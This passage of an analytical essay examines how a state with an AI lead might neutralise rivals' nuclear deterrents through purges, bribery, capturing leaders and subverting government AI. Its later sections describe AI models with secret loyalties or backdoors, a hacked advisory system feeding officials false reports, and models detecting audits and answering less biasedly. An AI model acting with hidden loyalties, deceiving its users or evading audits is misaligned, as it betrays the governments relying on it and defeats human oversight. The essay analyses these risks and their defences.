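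China has carried out the largest recent purge. *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart et al., 2026) counts 36 generals and lieutenant generals officially purged since the start of 2022. Another 65 were missing or possibly purged, judging by their absence from meetings they should have attended. These two groups include 41 of the 47 officers who were full generals in 2022 or became generals later. Investigators appear to have looked into 32 of the 35 officers Xi had promoted to full general since 2020.

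The Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based nuclear missiles, suffered most. Lin and colleagues report that the authorities have purged all four of its past commanders. Corrupt procurement, some of it dating to the service's creation in 2015, was a major reason, but Lin and colleagues think its control of the nuclear missiles also brought extra scrutiny. The officers a rival would most like to win over are therefore among those Xi watches most closely.

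In January 2026 the purge reached Zhang Youxia, the most senior general, whose father had been a close friend of Xi's father. In September the party leadership expelled Zhang and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the Joint Staff Department. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) reports the official findings that they had formed "self-serving cliques", been disloyal to the party, and taken huge bribes for helping others win promotion. Outsiders can't check these charges. But officers who buy promotions from a general owe him favours, so a suspicious ruler will struggle to separate corruption from disloyalty.

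A party plenum confirmed the expulsions of 16 military figures in October, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *PLA units pledge to root out toxic influences and entrenched problems* (2026). Lecturers then toured the armed forces to explain the party's new resolution on discipline, speaking directly to more than 101,000 people. The plenum also promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo. He helps run military discipline and is the only member of the Central Military Commission besides Xi, according to ABC News's *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

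Analysts generally think the purges have strengthened Xi's control. James Char, a scholar in Singapore, told The Straits Times that removing the protégés of Zhang Youxia and another senior officer had helped Xi further (*China's purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability*, 2026). A newly appointed general with no followers and a discipline inspector watching him is a poor recruit for a conspiracy. In Svolik's terms, China seems to be moving from contested towards established autocracy.

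The same purges reduce the value of staying loyal. A Chinese general might judge from the fate of those 47 officers that he has an 87 per cent chance of being purged. With a gain of 20, the earlier calculation implies that he should join a plot with only an 11 per cent chance of success. No general is publicly known to have tried. Some may believe that Xi purges only people who are genuinely corrupt or ambitious, and others may doubt that a plot has even an 11 per cent chance when they can't safely talk to anyone. Purges make insiders more discontented but less able to act together, and so far the second effect seems stronger.

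This balance could change if AI solved part of the coordination problem by giving discontented people a trusted channel, since coup-proofing works by keeping them apart. It might also change if Xi became ill, because officers would have to guess who could punish or reward them next. Svolik argues that bodies such as China's Politburo Standing Committee help leaders and their allies observe their dealings with each other, which makes a misunderstanding less likely to become a confrontation. As Xi relies less on such bodies, his remaining colleagues have fewer ways to check a rumour about what he intends. A rival could use false accusations to add to their fears or his.

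The purges harm the deterrent even without a foreign plot. Of 52 key military leadership posts that Lin and colleagues examined in February 2026, only 11 had a permanent holder, 23 had an acting one and at least 12 seemed vacant. Routine operations continued, but China took 19 days to begin a large exercise around Taiwan in April 2025 and 12 days in December, compared with three or four days in 2024. Lin and colleagues doubt whether the interim commanders could manage an unexpected crisis. By September dozens of less senior officers had filled important posts, according to The Straits Times, although five of the seven seats on the military commission were still empty.

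It would be dangerous for a rival to conclude from this that China would respond slowly or badly to a nuclear threat. Retaliation requires much less coordination than invading Taiwan, and China can order it days after an attack if enough of its missiles survive. The corruption itself may be a more serious weakness. Bloomberg reported in January 2024 that American intelligence had found missiles filled with water instead of fuel and silo lids that did not open properly. If that was true, contractors and officers had weakened part of the deterrent for money, without any foreign power having to recruit them.

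### Buying influence in democracies

Foreign governments have many legal ways to approach democratic politicians. American law bars foreigners from donating to election campaigns, but a foreign government can hire American lobbyists, who register as its agents and may donate their own money. It can also fund research institutes, invite legislators to conferences and open a factory in an important senator's state. An autocrat's generals would struggle to explain similar contacts to their own security services.

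A politician or officer can also expect a reward after leaving office. François Fillon, a former French prime minister, joined the boards of two Russian energy and petrochemical companies in 2021 and resigned after Russia invaded Ukraine the following February. The *Washington Post* found in 2022 that more than 500 retired American military personnel, including scores of generals and admirals, had taken jobs with foreign governments since 2015. These jobs were generally legal, and they aren't evidence that anyone changed a decision while in office. But people who hope for such a job may become a little more accommodating years beforehand, even if no one has made them an offer.

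This kind of delayed reward is much less useful against China. A retired general there could hardly join the board of an American company. Retirement also doesn't protect him from being purged, since eleven of the officers in Lin and colleagues' data were purged after they had left.

Some foreign governments simply bribe politicians. In July 2024 a New York jury convicted Senator Bob Menendez of taking bribes and acting as an agent of Egypt. He had been the senior Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and later its chairman. Prosecutors showed that he had secretly written a letter for Egypt asking other senators to release $300 million in military aid, and had passed on information about the staff of the American embassy in Cairo. Investigators found more than $480,000 in cash and gold bars at his home. A judge sentenced him to 11 years in prison.

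Nathan Gill, a former member of the European Parliament who later led Reform UK in Wales, pleaded guilty in 2025 to eight counts of bribery. He had taken about £40,000 from Oleg Voloshyn, a pro-Russian Ukrainian politician, for making statements favorable to Moscow in the parliament and on television. He was sentenced to ten and a half years in prison.

The bribes both men took were small compared with the value of a weapons programme, but neither man gave his sponsor control of national policy. Menendez had real power over foreign aid and arms sales, though he could not have closed a missile base. Gill mostly supplied speeches. Convictions are also a biased sample, because they leave out people who were never caught and people who gave similar help legally. Still, these cases show that a foreign government or its friends can buy help from a senior legislator in a nuclear-armed democracy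 without superhuman AI.

AI could make the search for such people more systematic. In August 2025 researchers at Vanderbilt University described leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company that used AI to study public opinion and produce tailored propaganda. According to the documents, it had collected profiles of 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and public thinkers. GoLaxy disputed the account. Having a profile of a politician is not enough to influence them, and lobbyists have kept files on legislators for decades. But an AI system could keep these files current for every legislator, staff member and local party official, and suggest whom to approach and with what argument.

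Much of this influence would be legal persuasion. If a senator already doubts that the country needs land-based missiles, a foreign government might arrange for a respected former officer to send her a good paper making that case. The paper might be right. Neither of them would have taken a bribe, so prosecutors would have no crime to find.

### Many accessible officials or a few guarded ones

How much a foreign power gains from access to many officials depends on how divided they already are. Suppose the US House of Representatives is about to reject a cut to a missile programme by 220 votes to 215. If each of the 220 has an independent 2 per cent chance of giving in to foreign influence, the chance that at least three change their votes and reverse the result is about 82 per cent. Opponents of the cut could also be trying to persuade wavering members.

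If the majority were 300 to 135, the foreign power would need 83 members to change sides. With a 2 per cent chance of winning over each member of the majority, it could expect to gain only about six, so success would be practically impossible. A vote on money for one type of missile might be close, but support for keeping a nuclear arsenal is far from evenly divided in any of the three Western nuclear powers.

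In 2016, British MPs voted by a majority of 355 to replace the Trident submarines, so 178 supporters would have had to switch sides to defeat the motion. Bribing them at the price of Gill's services would have cost about £7 million, far less than one submarine. The main obstacle would have been exposure. Even if each MP had only a 5 per cent chance of reporting the bribe, the probability that all 178 kept quiet would have been roughly one in 9,000.

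A party leadership can considerably reduce the number of people who need to be won over. British MPs usually vote as their party instructs them, so winning over a prime minister and a few senior ministers might bring along a hundred other MPs. The ministers would have to justify the decision to people who had not been bribed, but they could present it as a way to save money. American parties have less control over their members, which makes them slower to change direction and easier to influence one member at a time.

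Accessible officials are a greater weakness when the attacker wants information or delay. A committee chairman can hold up a nomination, an assistant can copy a briefing, and a few influential skeptics can delay a submarine by a year. An attacker who kept this up for long enough could make the deterrent smaller or less reliable. But open politics also gives rivals, journalists and prosecutors more chances to notice, and loyal officials can publicly oppose each cut.

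In a closed regime the attacker has fewer and riskier opportunities, but each insider may matter much more. An attacker who won over the head of a ruler's bodyguard could change the government overnight. Since O'Rourke's data contain no successful case against a nuclear-armed great power, it is hard to say how much AI would have to improve the odds before an attempt made sense. A failed attempt would leave a hostile and frightened ruler who still had his missiles.

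Coup-proofing also changes whom an attacker has to win over. When China's Central Military Commission had seven members, an attacker needed four for a majority. By October 2026 it had two, Xi and a discipline inspector whom he could remove. On most questions about China's nuclear forces, a foreign power would gain little from winning over anyone but Xi.

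## Capturing the leader or the AI systems the government relies on

A foreign power that would gain little by winning over China's generals could instead try to win over Xi Jinping himself, or to compromise the AI systems that he and his officials rely on. Both methods could also work against a democracy, since an American president or a British prime minister has as much personal control over launching nuclear weapons as most dictators do.

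### The leader as a target

An attacker has much longer to try to influence an autocrat than an elected leader. Vladimir Putin has been Russia's president or prime minister since 1999, Kim Jong Un has ruled North Korea since 2011, and Xi has led China since 2012. An American president normally gets eight years at most, and Britain changed its prime minister five times between July 2016 and July 2024. If a foreign intelligence service needed five years to get a trusted friend close to a British prime minister, that prime minister might leave office first.

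Elected leaders also hear more criticism. They argue with cabinet colleagues who have supporters of their own, and hostile reporters question them in public. A long-serving autocrat may mostly see people who depend on him. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models how this can happen even to a rational dictator. In the model, repression makes him safer for now but gives him more to lose if he loses power. He therefore increasingly prefers loyal subordinates to competent ones, so he makes more mistakes and nobody can stop him. Three days before the 2022 invasion, Putin humiliated his foreign intelligence chief on television for hesitating over an answer, which probably discouraged others from raising doubts.

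Although the model explains a ruler's own mistakes rather than foreign control, it implies that anyone who gains such a ruler's confidence will meet few people able and willing to contradict them. Gaining that confidence is difficult, partly because the ruler's isolation also keeps outsiders away. Putin reportedly avoids the internet and reads paper folders that his staff and security services prepare. An AI could hardly win his trust through daily conversation, so an attacker would have to influence the people or software that prepare the folders.

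Democratic leaders can be badly misled too. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball invented an account of mobile germ-weapon laboratories, and the United States used it to help justify invading Iraq in 2003. Journalists and investigators exposed the error only after the invasion. But American leaders were already inclined to believe the story, and an attacker would find it much harder to convince a president never to retaliate.

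Foreign agents have got close to democratic leaders too. Günter Guillaume, an East German spy, became a personal aide to the West German chancellor Willy Brandt. He passed on secrets, but there is no good evidence that he changed Brandt's policies. Brandt resigned within two weeks of Guillaume's arrest in April 1974. The operation had backfired on East Germany, which had bribed a member of parliament two years earlier to keep Brandt in office.

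### Suspicion and personal survival

Dictators expect people to deceive them, which should make them harder to capture, but a suspicious ruler may distrust the wrong people. In the spring of 1941, Joseph Stalin received many warnings that Germany was about to invade. He dismissed them, partly because he thought Britain was trying to drag him into a war. This suspicion helped Germany, whose deception encouraged him to think the troops on his border were there for some other purpose.

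The ruler's interest in staying alive is a stronger protection. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003. When NATO aircraft bombed his forces in 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry said that the promises made to Libya had been a trick to disarm it before attacking. Rebels killed Gaddafi that October. To persuade Kim Jong Un to dismantle his weapons, even a superhumanly persuasive AI would have to convince him that he would be safer without them, despite what happened to Gaddafi.

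Nuclear weapons protect a ruler much better from foreign armies than from his own bodyguards. A rival state with excellent intelligence could offer to warn him of plots, and in return ask only that he consult it on important decisions. He could keep his missiles, so he would not have to trust a promise made in exchange for disarming, as Gaddafi did when he gave up his nuclear program. A personalist ruler has more reason to accept such an offer than a president who can retire safely.

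Belarus shows how much a frightened ruler may give a patron. When mass protests threatened Alexander Lukashenko in 2020, Putin promised him police reinforcements and a $1.5 billion loan. Lukashenko survived, and in 2022 he let Russian troops invade Ukraine from Belarus. He later accepted Russian nuclear weapons in Belarus, but he kept his own army out of the fighting. A Russian or Chinese ruler would have much more bargaining power than Lukashenko, who had no nuclear weapons of his own, and would probably want several independent sources of warning before he trusted a foreign one.

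Personal stakes therefore seem to make dictators very resistant to dismantling and somewhat less resistant to subordination. It is less clear how these stakes affect their willingness to fire. A ruler who mainly wants to survive has strong reason to threaten retaliation, but he might prefer surrender and a comfortable exile to carrying out the threat.

### Are dictatorships easier for AI to take over?

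The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks AI will make it easier to control a dictator. As he told Nathan Gardels in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, one person makes the decisions in a dictatorship, so whoever controls that person controls the state. A democracy spreads decisions among companies, associations, courts and levels of government, and it has ways of correcting its leaders' mistakes. Harari also argues that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, while powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. A dictator who adopts advanced AI gains a new subordinate that he may be unable to control. Harari thinks an AI could very easily manipulate a paranoid ruler such as Putin.

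Harari gives no evidence for that last claim, and his Roman history supports only part of the argument. Rome had no democratic movement that could have overthrown an emperor, so the comparison can't show that emperors were easier to manipulate than elected leaders. The wives, generals and guards who controlled emperors had soldiers, family ties or physical access, while an AI starts with none of these and depends on the ruler's staff to connect it to his files. Harari acknowledges a related obstacle, which is that people at the top don't trust the algorithm enough.

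Harari is also mainly worried about AI that acts for itself. A foreign power would need an AI that worked for it but that the ruler trusted, as happens to China in AI 2027. This is harder to arrange than an AI that is merely influential.

The political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) raise a different problem for autocrats who use AI. In *Spirals of Delusion*, they argue that AI will change democracies and autocracies themselves more than the rivalry between them. It may deepen divisions in democracies, while in autocracies they expect it to create a false appearance of agreement that hides divisions until it is too late.

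In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) explains why more data may not help. Officials falsify figures that affect their careers, and citizens avoid saying what they think. A system trained on this material learns the falsehoods, and few people are free to point them out. Farrell describes a test by Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student, who ran 10 million posts from the Chinese platform Weibo through a Chinese company's model for scoring political sensitivity. More censored data barely improved the model, but uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly because they included things that Weibo users had learned not to say.

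Newer AI may have less of this problem if it can draw on payment records, phone locations and chatbot logs, which officials would find harder to falsify than a provincial report. But Yang's result also suggests that an autocracy that improves its AI with foreign material would expose it to foreign influence, because the government doesn't control that material and a foreign power could write some of it.

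Even with good data, a ruler would face what Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian call a "calibration dilemma" in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026). Suppose an AI system screens 2,000 officers, ten of whom are plotting. A low threshold for suspicion might catch nine plotters but also flag 5 per cent of the loyal officers, about 100 people. A higher threshold might flag only ten loyal officers but miss six plotters. An attacker who secretly changed the threshold could make the ruler purge loyal officers or overlook disloyal ones, and either result might look like an ordinary error.

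Bad information makes a ruler easier to deceive but also harder to predict, so it doesn't necessarily make him easy to control. For example, an attacker that fed Putin false reassurance about NATO might lead him to relax or to launch another invasion.

### Hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Forethought's 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar is the most detailed work on using AI to seize a government. They are mainly concerned about a president, general or AI executive seizing power in their own country. They identify three dangers: AI workers that openly obey one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a small group's exclusive access to the best AI.

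A secretly loyal AI system appears to serve its users while working for someone else. The head of an AI company might have each generation of models build this loyalty into the next, until the government and the army were using secretly loyal models. Exclusive access to advanced AI could also let that person plan better than any opponent. Davidson also says in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that a would-be autocrat now needs many human helpers, whose consciences limit what he can do, and that AI could replace those helpers.

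A foreign state could use some of these methods. This table's second column is a judgement based on the domestic cases Davidson and his co-authors describe.

| Domestic method | Use to a foreign state |
|---|---|
| Make AI workers openly obey one leader | Only through a leader it has already captured |
| Hide a loyalty in AI that the government uses | Possible by hacking, recruiting insiders or supplying the system |
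| Plan with much better AI than anyone else has | Available to a state far ahead in AI, but without a head of state's legal powers |
| Hack military AI systems | Possible, but likely to look like an attack |
| Secretly build a robot army inside the country | Impractical without control of factories there |

A foreign state can't invoke emergency powers in the target country or order its ministries to adopt particular software. It usually has less control over a model's training than the company that makes it. A state whose own companies supply the target is an exception, because it can pressure the people who legitimately control the system.

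The first row may matter most for nuclear weapons. If obedient AI systems ran the bases and robots handled the warheads, a captured ruler would need far fewer officers and technicians to agree to dismantle the arsenal. Automation that protects a dictator from disloyal generals would therefore make capturing the dictator more useful. Capturing an elected president would also become more useful if the law let military AI obey the president alone.

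Hidden loyalties could also matter during a crisis. In one of Davidson's scenarios, plotters hack the AI system that most officers consult so that it falsely reports that a coup has already succeeded. A foreign power could use a similar deception during a nuclear confrontation. A hacked system might tell the president that his commanders would refuse a launch order, and tell the commanders that he had decided to back down. The confusion might prevent a decision before the missiles land, but surviving submarines could still retaliate once officials had phoned one another and discovered the deception.

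A more patient attacker might aim only to make advice slightly more favourable to itself over many years. Suppose a government makes 200 decisions about a rival, each normally as likely to be firm as conciliatory. If biased briefings raise the chance of a conciliatory decision to 55 per cent, the government will make about ten extra concessions. An excess of ten or more would occur about 9 per cent of the time without any bias, so the record alone would be weak evidence of bias. However, a few extra concessions fall far short of giving up a deterrent. To achieve that, the bias would have to become much larger or affect a few crucial decisions, which would give people more reason to notice it.

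The technology for this is still incomplete. *AI Integrity*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes political bias, which ordinary testing can usually find, from backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it encounters a trigger. The paper treats backdoors as already feasible. It describes the models available when it was written as not yet aware or capable enough to scheme for an attacker across many situations, but expects they may be soon.

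*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that researchers have already trained models with narrow secret loyalties, which auditors missed when they could only question the models. A less deliberate example appeared in July 2025, when users found that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who made it.

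### Checking an AI adviser

A government can protect itself by using AI from several suppliers and comparing the answers. Suppose each of three models has an independent 10 per cent chance of being compromised. The chance that at least two are compromised, and can outvote the third, is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Using three models is much safer than relying on one, provided that they don't share training data or a common ancestor. The voting rule also matters. If officials act on a warning only when all three models give it, one compromised model can suppress it, and the chance that at least one is compromised is 27 per cent. If they investigate any warning, an attacker has to compromise all three models to suppress it, but a single compromised model can waste officials' time with false alarms.

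The US government has several AI suppliers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes agreements in 2025 that gave federal agencies access to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies. But officials seldom compare different models' answers to the same question, and congressional staff use much the same products as the agencies they oversee. According to IAPS, more than 60 per cent of federal employees use AI every day. Elections protect a democracy better from a captured leader than from a captured AI supplier, because a new president brings new advisers but doesn't necessarily change the software.

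Audits can help if auditors get enough access. The Foundation for American Innovation describes an experiment in which researchers hid a goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. The teams that could inspect the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only ask it questions failed. Questioning can still help detect crude bias. If bias shifted a result from 50 to 55 per cent, 200 real decisions might not reveal it, but it would be obvious over 10,000 test questions unless the model detected the test and gave less biased answers.

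Governments also have more incentive to look for some hidden loyalties in AI systems than for others. American intelligence agencies want to find foreign loyalties, and their research agency has spent several years studying whether anyone can detect concealed behaviour in reused models, according to Resilience Media (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation worries that the same agencies wouldn't look for loyalty to the president, because they work for him, so it recommends an evaluator that answers to Congress.

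A dictator has at least as much reason as a president to look for foreign loyalties in his AI systems. He may also like having several competing systems check one another, as his rival security services do. He would have more trouble with independent auditors, because an auditor who can declare his AI disloyal gains power over him, and one who depends on him may be afraid to report that his favourite system is compromised. He is also likely to want the whole system to obey him personally, so anyone who gained control of his account or learned to imitate his orders could control it.

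Human advisers offer a simpler check, as long as they keep some sources that no AI has summarised. For example, a retired ambassador who phones a colleague abroad may notice that a briefing is wrong. Democracies have many such people in parliaments, universities and newspapers, but their governments can dismiss expert officials or come to rely on AI out of convenience. An autocrat has fewer independent advisers and more reason to fear them. China's party organisation still gives Xi several channels of information, whereas Kim has fewer other sources to check if he gets the same account from his inner circle and his AI.

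### Where Britain, Russia and Pakistan get their AI

The United States and China can build leading AI at home, so they can inspect its training as well as the finished system. Most other nuclear states have to use foreign models or weaker ones of their own. France, for example, has Mistral, whose models trail the best American ones.

Britain relies heavily on American companies. Its government signed partnership agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in 2025, and its defence ministry is a large customer of the American data company Palantir. Britain also has an unusually capable AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before their release. American suppliers should give Britain some protection against Chinese interference, because they have their own reasons to keep China out, but they would offer little against the United States itself. Britain already accepts a similar risk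 by taking its Trident missiles from a pool shared with the US Navy, and a US attempt to subvert Britain still seems very unlikely.

Russia has more domestic AI than its weak position suggests. The state-controlled bank Sberbank makes GigaChat, and Yandex also has its own models. But Western sanctions restrict Russia's supply of advanced chips, and Yandex has built at least one system on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A government can run an open model on its own computers, so the maker can't read the government's questions or switch the model off. The government can also inspect the weights, but it doesn't get the full training data, and any hidden behaviour in the original model might survive in the Russian version. Moscow could refuse Chinese models for its most sensitive work, but it would have to accept less capable systems.

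Pakistan has no leading AI company, and outsiders know little about which systems its army uses. China supplied about four-fifths of Pakistan's imported weapons in the early 2020s, so Chinese military AI would be a natural choice. Pakistani civilians and officials can also use American chatbots. A supplier that wanted influence over nuclear policy would gain most if the army chief's staff used its systems. China has little reason to use such influence to disarm Pakistan, whose nuclear weapons help keep India preoccupied. It might instead want Pakistan to consult it before a crisis with India became dangerous, which Pakistan's generals could accept because they would not have to give up any warheads.

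## How quickly each route could work

A state with a large lead in AI may not keep it for long. Pimpale estimates in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the United States leads China by about seven months, though he expects leads to grow once AI does more of the research on its successors. If a rival could catch up in two years, a political campaign that takes ten would be too slow. Even a state that expected to stay ahead would want to finish quickly, because a long campaign gives the target more chances to notice it.

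On any route, the attacker has to prepare the campaign, persuade some people, bring someone into office or under its control, consolidate that person's position, and then alter the nuclear force or prevent its use. AI could greatly shorten preparation and persuasion, which consist mostly of research, writing and conversation. It could do less to shorten delays caused by election dates, suspicious officers and the handling of warheads.

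### An election, a palace coup and a captured leader

This table gives rough durations without advanced AI. They are judgements based on past cases, most of which had nothing to do with disarmament.

| Stage | Election | Palace coup | Capture of a sitting leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Months to years | Months | Years, or months if someone near the leader is for sale |
| Changing minds | Years, if a large party has to change its policy | Weeks to months, among a few dozen people | Months to years |
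| Gaining office or control | A fixed date, or 3 to 6 weeks after a leader calls an early election | Hours to days | No separate event |
| Consolidation | Weeks, with a secure majority | Months to years | Little, while the capture stays secret |
| Altering the force | Days to disable it, years to dismantle it | The same, if the officers agree | None, if the leader simply won't fire |

Election dates are the hardest part for an attacker to change. The next American presidential election is in November 2028, and the president can't bring it forward. Britain must hold a general election by August 2029, but a prime minister can call one sooner. In 2024, Rishi Sunak gave six weeks' notice, and Emmanuel Macron gave three when he dissolved France's National Assembly. An attacker with good AI could have a campaign ready at any time, which would help most when an early election surprised everyone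 else.

Britain can also change its prime minister without a general election. Liz Truss announced her resignation on 20 October 2022, and Rishi Sunak replaced her five days later. Control of British nuclear weapons can therefore pass to a new person in less than a week, although an attacker might have spent years getting its preferred candidate into position.

Coups are short once they begin. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues plotted against him for months in 1964, then called him back from holiday and removed him within two days. In October 1999, Pakistan's army took power within hours of the prime minister's attempt to dismiss General Pervez Musharraf. Turkish officers who began a coup on the evening of 15 July 2016 had lost by the next morning. AI could help plotters find one another sooner, but they might still have to wait for an opportunity, such as the ruler's illness. Pimpale points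 out that in 2035 Vladimir Putin will be 82 and Xi Jinping 81, so an attacker could prepare for a succession without knowing when it would come.

Getting a trusted person close to a leader has often taken much longer. Günter Guillaume moved to West Germany in 1956 and became Willy Brandt's personal aide only in 1972. Soviet intelligence recruited Kim Philby in 1934, six years before he joined the British secret service. AI can't make an employer promote a recruit sooner, but it could help find someone who already has access and is willing to use it. According to prosecutors, Senator Bob Menendez first met Egyptian officials in early 2018 and was secretly helping Egypt within months.

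A new ruler may also need time to gain control of the armed forces. Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 but did not replace his defence minister until May 1987, after a West German teenager embarrassed the military by landing a light aircraft beside Red Square. Gorbachev then removed many other senior officers, and that December he signed the treaty that eliminated the Euromissiles. A ruler whom officers suspected of serving a foreign power would probably need longer than Gorbachev, whom no foreign power had put in office.

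### What faster persuasion would save

Suppose that a foreign power needs six years to disarm a democracy. It spends two years persuading a party and the voters, and another four waiting for an election and for technicians to dismantle the warheads. If AI makes the persuasion ten times faster, the whole route takes

2 ÷ 10 + 4 = 4.2 years

Persuasion now takes about ten weeks, but the total time has fallen by only 30 per cent. Even if persuasion were instant, the other steps would take four years. Speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part originally took, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Pimpale applies it to military research, where even an infinitely capable AI would have to wait for people to run experiments.

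The election calendar can greatly increase the time saved by faster persuasion or reduce it to zero. If an election is 18 months away and the next is five years later, a two-year campaign misses the first and has to wait until month 78. A ten-week campaign can be ready for the first election, five years sooner. But if the first election is 30 months away, both campaigns are ready for it, and faster persuasion saves no time.

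A fast campaign should also come shortly before the vote, since in the longest persuasion experiment only 14 per cent of AI's effect remained after five to ten months. But the party has to adopt the policy before then. After Labour's conference backed unilateral disarmament in 1980, the party had to wait three years for an election, and carrying out the policy could have taken until 1988. Better arguments would not have shortened those eight years much unless the government had called an earlier election.

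### Disabling an arsenal and taking it apart

Some of the four years for dismantling and waiting may be unnecessary if the attacker only wants the weapons out of use. The Scottish Affairs Committee's *The Referendum on Separation for Scotland*, a House of Commons report from 2012, examined a timetable that the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament's Scottish branch had drawn up for Trident:

| Step | Time from the start |
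|---|---|
| Submarines stop patrolling and crews give up the launch keys and triggers | 7 days |
| Technicians disable the missiles | 8 days |
| Specialists take the warheads off the submarines | 8 weeks |
| Convoys have moved every warhead out of Scotland | 2 years |
| Technicians in England have dismantled the warheads | 4 years |

The Coulport depot didn't have enough space or staff to unload all three armed submarines at once, and road convoys could carry only nine or ten of Britain's 225 warheads a month. AI might improve the schedule or the training of new crews, but the work couldn't go much faster without more lorries and specialists. Two American nuclear experts, Bruce Blair and Richard Garwin, thought the timetable credible, and Blair said it might be possible to finish sooner.

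Britain would have no usable deterrent after about a week if it could recall the submarine on patrol that quickly. A new government could easily reverse this by returning the keys and triggers. After eight weeks it would have to reload the warheads, which takes about a week to ten days for a single submarine. An attacker that wanted one concession might need only those first weeks, but one that wanted Britain never to rearm would need the full four years and perhaps longer.

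The United States has taken warheads apart at very different speeds. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024), it dismantled 1,393 in 1995 and only 69 in 2023. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a page they keep updated, estimate that Russia dismantles 50 to 200 a year. Applying these rates to their estimates of the two countries' total inventories in 2026, including retired warheads, gives the following:

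| Country and rate | Warheads | Years to dismantle all of them |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1,393 a year | 5,042 | 3.6 |
| United States, 69 a year | 5,042 | 73 |
| Russia, 200 a year | 5,420 | 27 |
| Russia, 50 a year | 5,420 | 108 |

The American rate is low mostly because dismantling is a low priority. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Pantex Plant FY 2025 Congressional Budget Request* (2024) shows that 2 per cent of the request for the Texas plant that does this work was for dismantling and 96 per cent was for weapons production. A government determined to disarm could presumably get much closer to the 1995 rate. Smaller arsenals might take little time to dismantle, even without large plants. North Korea's roughly 60 warheads would take about a year at the pace of the British timetable.

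Retiring warheads is much faster than dismantling them. A retired American warhead is off its missile or aircraft and no longer works, but most of its parts are still together. The American stockpile, which excludes retired warheads, fell by 5,300 between 1991 and 1992, more than the total of about 3,700 that Kristensen and colleagues estimate for today. At that pace, a president could retire the whole stockpile within a year if Congress and the armed forces went along.

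Changes in readiness can take less than a day. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced large unilateral cuts in American nuclear forces. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch 2012) describes how bomber crews at 11 bases taxied their aircraft away from the alert areas the next day. By that evening, for the first time in more than 30 years, no American bombers were on alert. The country still had its missiles and submarines as a deterrent, but Bush's order shows how quickly a democratic leader can act when the armed forces accept the decision.

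### When a leader's refusal matters at once

Capturing a leader could avoid the slow work on warheads. If a ruler secretly decides never to retaliate, his decision matters in the next crisis, even one that begins the same day.

Suppose that winning over a ruler normally takes five years. If AI made the whole process ten times faster, it would take six months. But if the attacker spends three of those years waiting for a friendly official to reach a post near the ruler, and AI can't shorten the wait, the total is

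2 ÷ 10 + 3 = 3.2 years

That is only a year less than the election route in the earlier example. The six-month figure is realistic only if the attacker can reach the ruler through someone he already trusts or software he already uses. Trust may also be hard to build quickly. A ruler might welcome advice from an old friend after two years of ordinary contact, but become suspicious if the friend proposed a complete new foreign policy in the second week.

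In a nuclear attack, the attacker would need the leader to hold off retaliating for only a short time. Pimpale estimates that leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and order retaliation, whereas missiles from a submarine near the coast could arrive in less than ten. A leader who did nothing for half an hour could lose most of the missiles in silos. Submarines at sea would survive, so the attacker would also have to expect the leader's successors not to retaliate.

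The rival may need more time to find out whether the leader has really changed, since after an attack he might not stand by what he had said in private. The rival could test him first with smaller demands, such as access to a disputed fishing ground. Each demand might take weeks to settle, and the leader's colleagues would be watching the results too.

### Politics compared with a disarming strike

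In the 80,000 Hours interview, Sam Winter-Levy argued that the critical question is how many months or years AI progress takes to become an advantage over other states, compared with how long the states whose arsenals are newly threatened take to adapt. If the advantage comes faster, there will be periods when a deterrent is vulnerable. This could happen because AI improves very suddenly, or because governments adapt slowly for bureaucratic or political reasons.

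The Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter, for example, and from roughly the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy tracked them well, but never well enough for a disarming strike. Winter-Levy expects institutions to slow the leading state as well. That state would have to test new systems and update its military doctrine, and its leaders might hesitate to gamble on a strike they couldn't rehearse against the real target.

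Pimpale estimates that an AI-enabled disarming strike would become possible two to five years after a state gained a sufficient lead in AI. During that time, the state would have to put surveillance satellites and perhaps 100,000 interceptors into orbit. The lower end seems ambitious, since *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives three years as the Trump administration's estimate for building the Golden Dome missile defence and considers even that optimistic.

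Pimpale sets his scenario in the mid-2030s, partly because he doesn't expect AI to complete tasks lasting several days until the early 2030s. By late 2026 the best models were already finishing many software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the necessary lead could come sooner than he assumes. His estimate of two to five years would still apply once that lead exists.

On these figures, political routes could be quicker than a disarming strike, but an attacker couldn't rely on their timing. The election example takes 4.2 years, near the top of Pimpale's range, and a badly timed election could push it well beyond that. In the examples, capturing a leader takes between six months and 3.2 years. A coup might take less than a year or never happen. Engineers can at least build and test satellites on a schedule, but an attacker that completed them all might still lack the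 confidence to strike.

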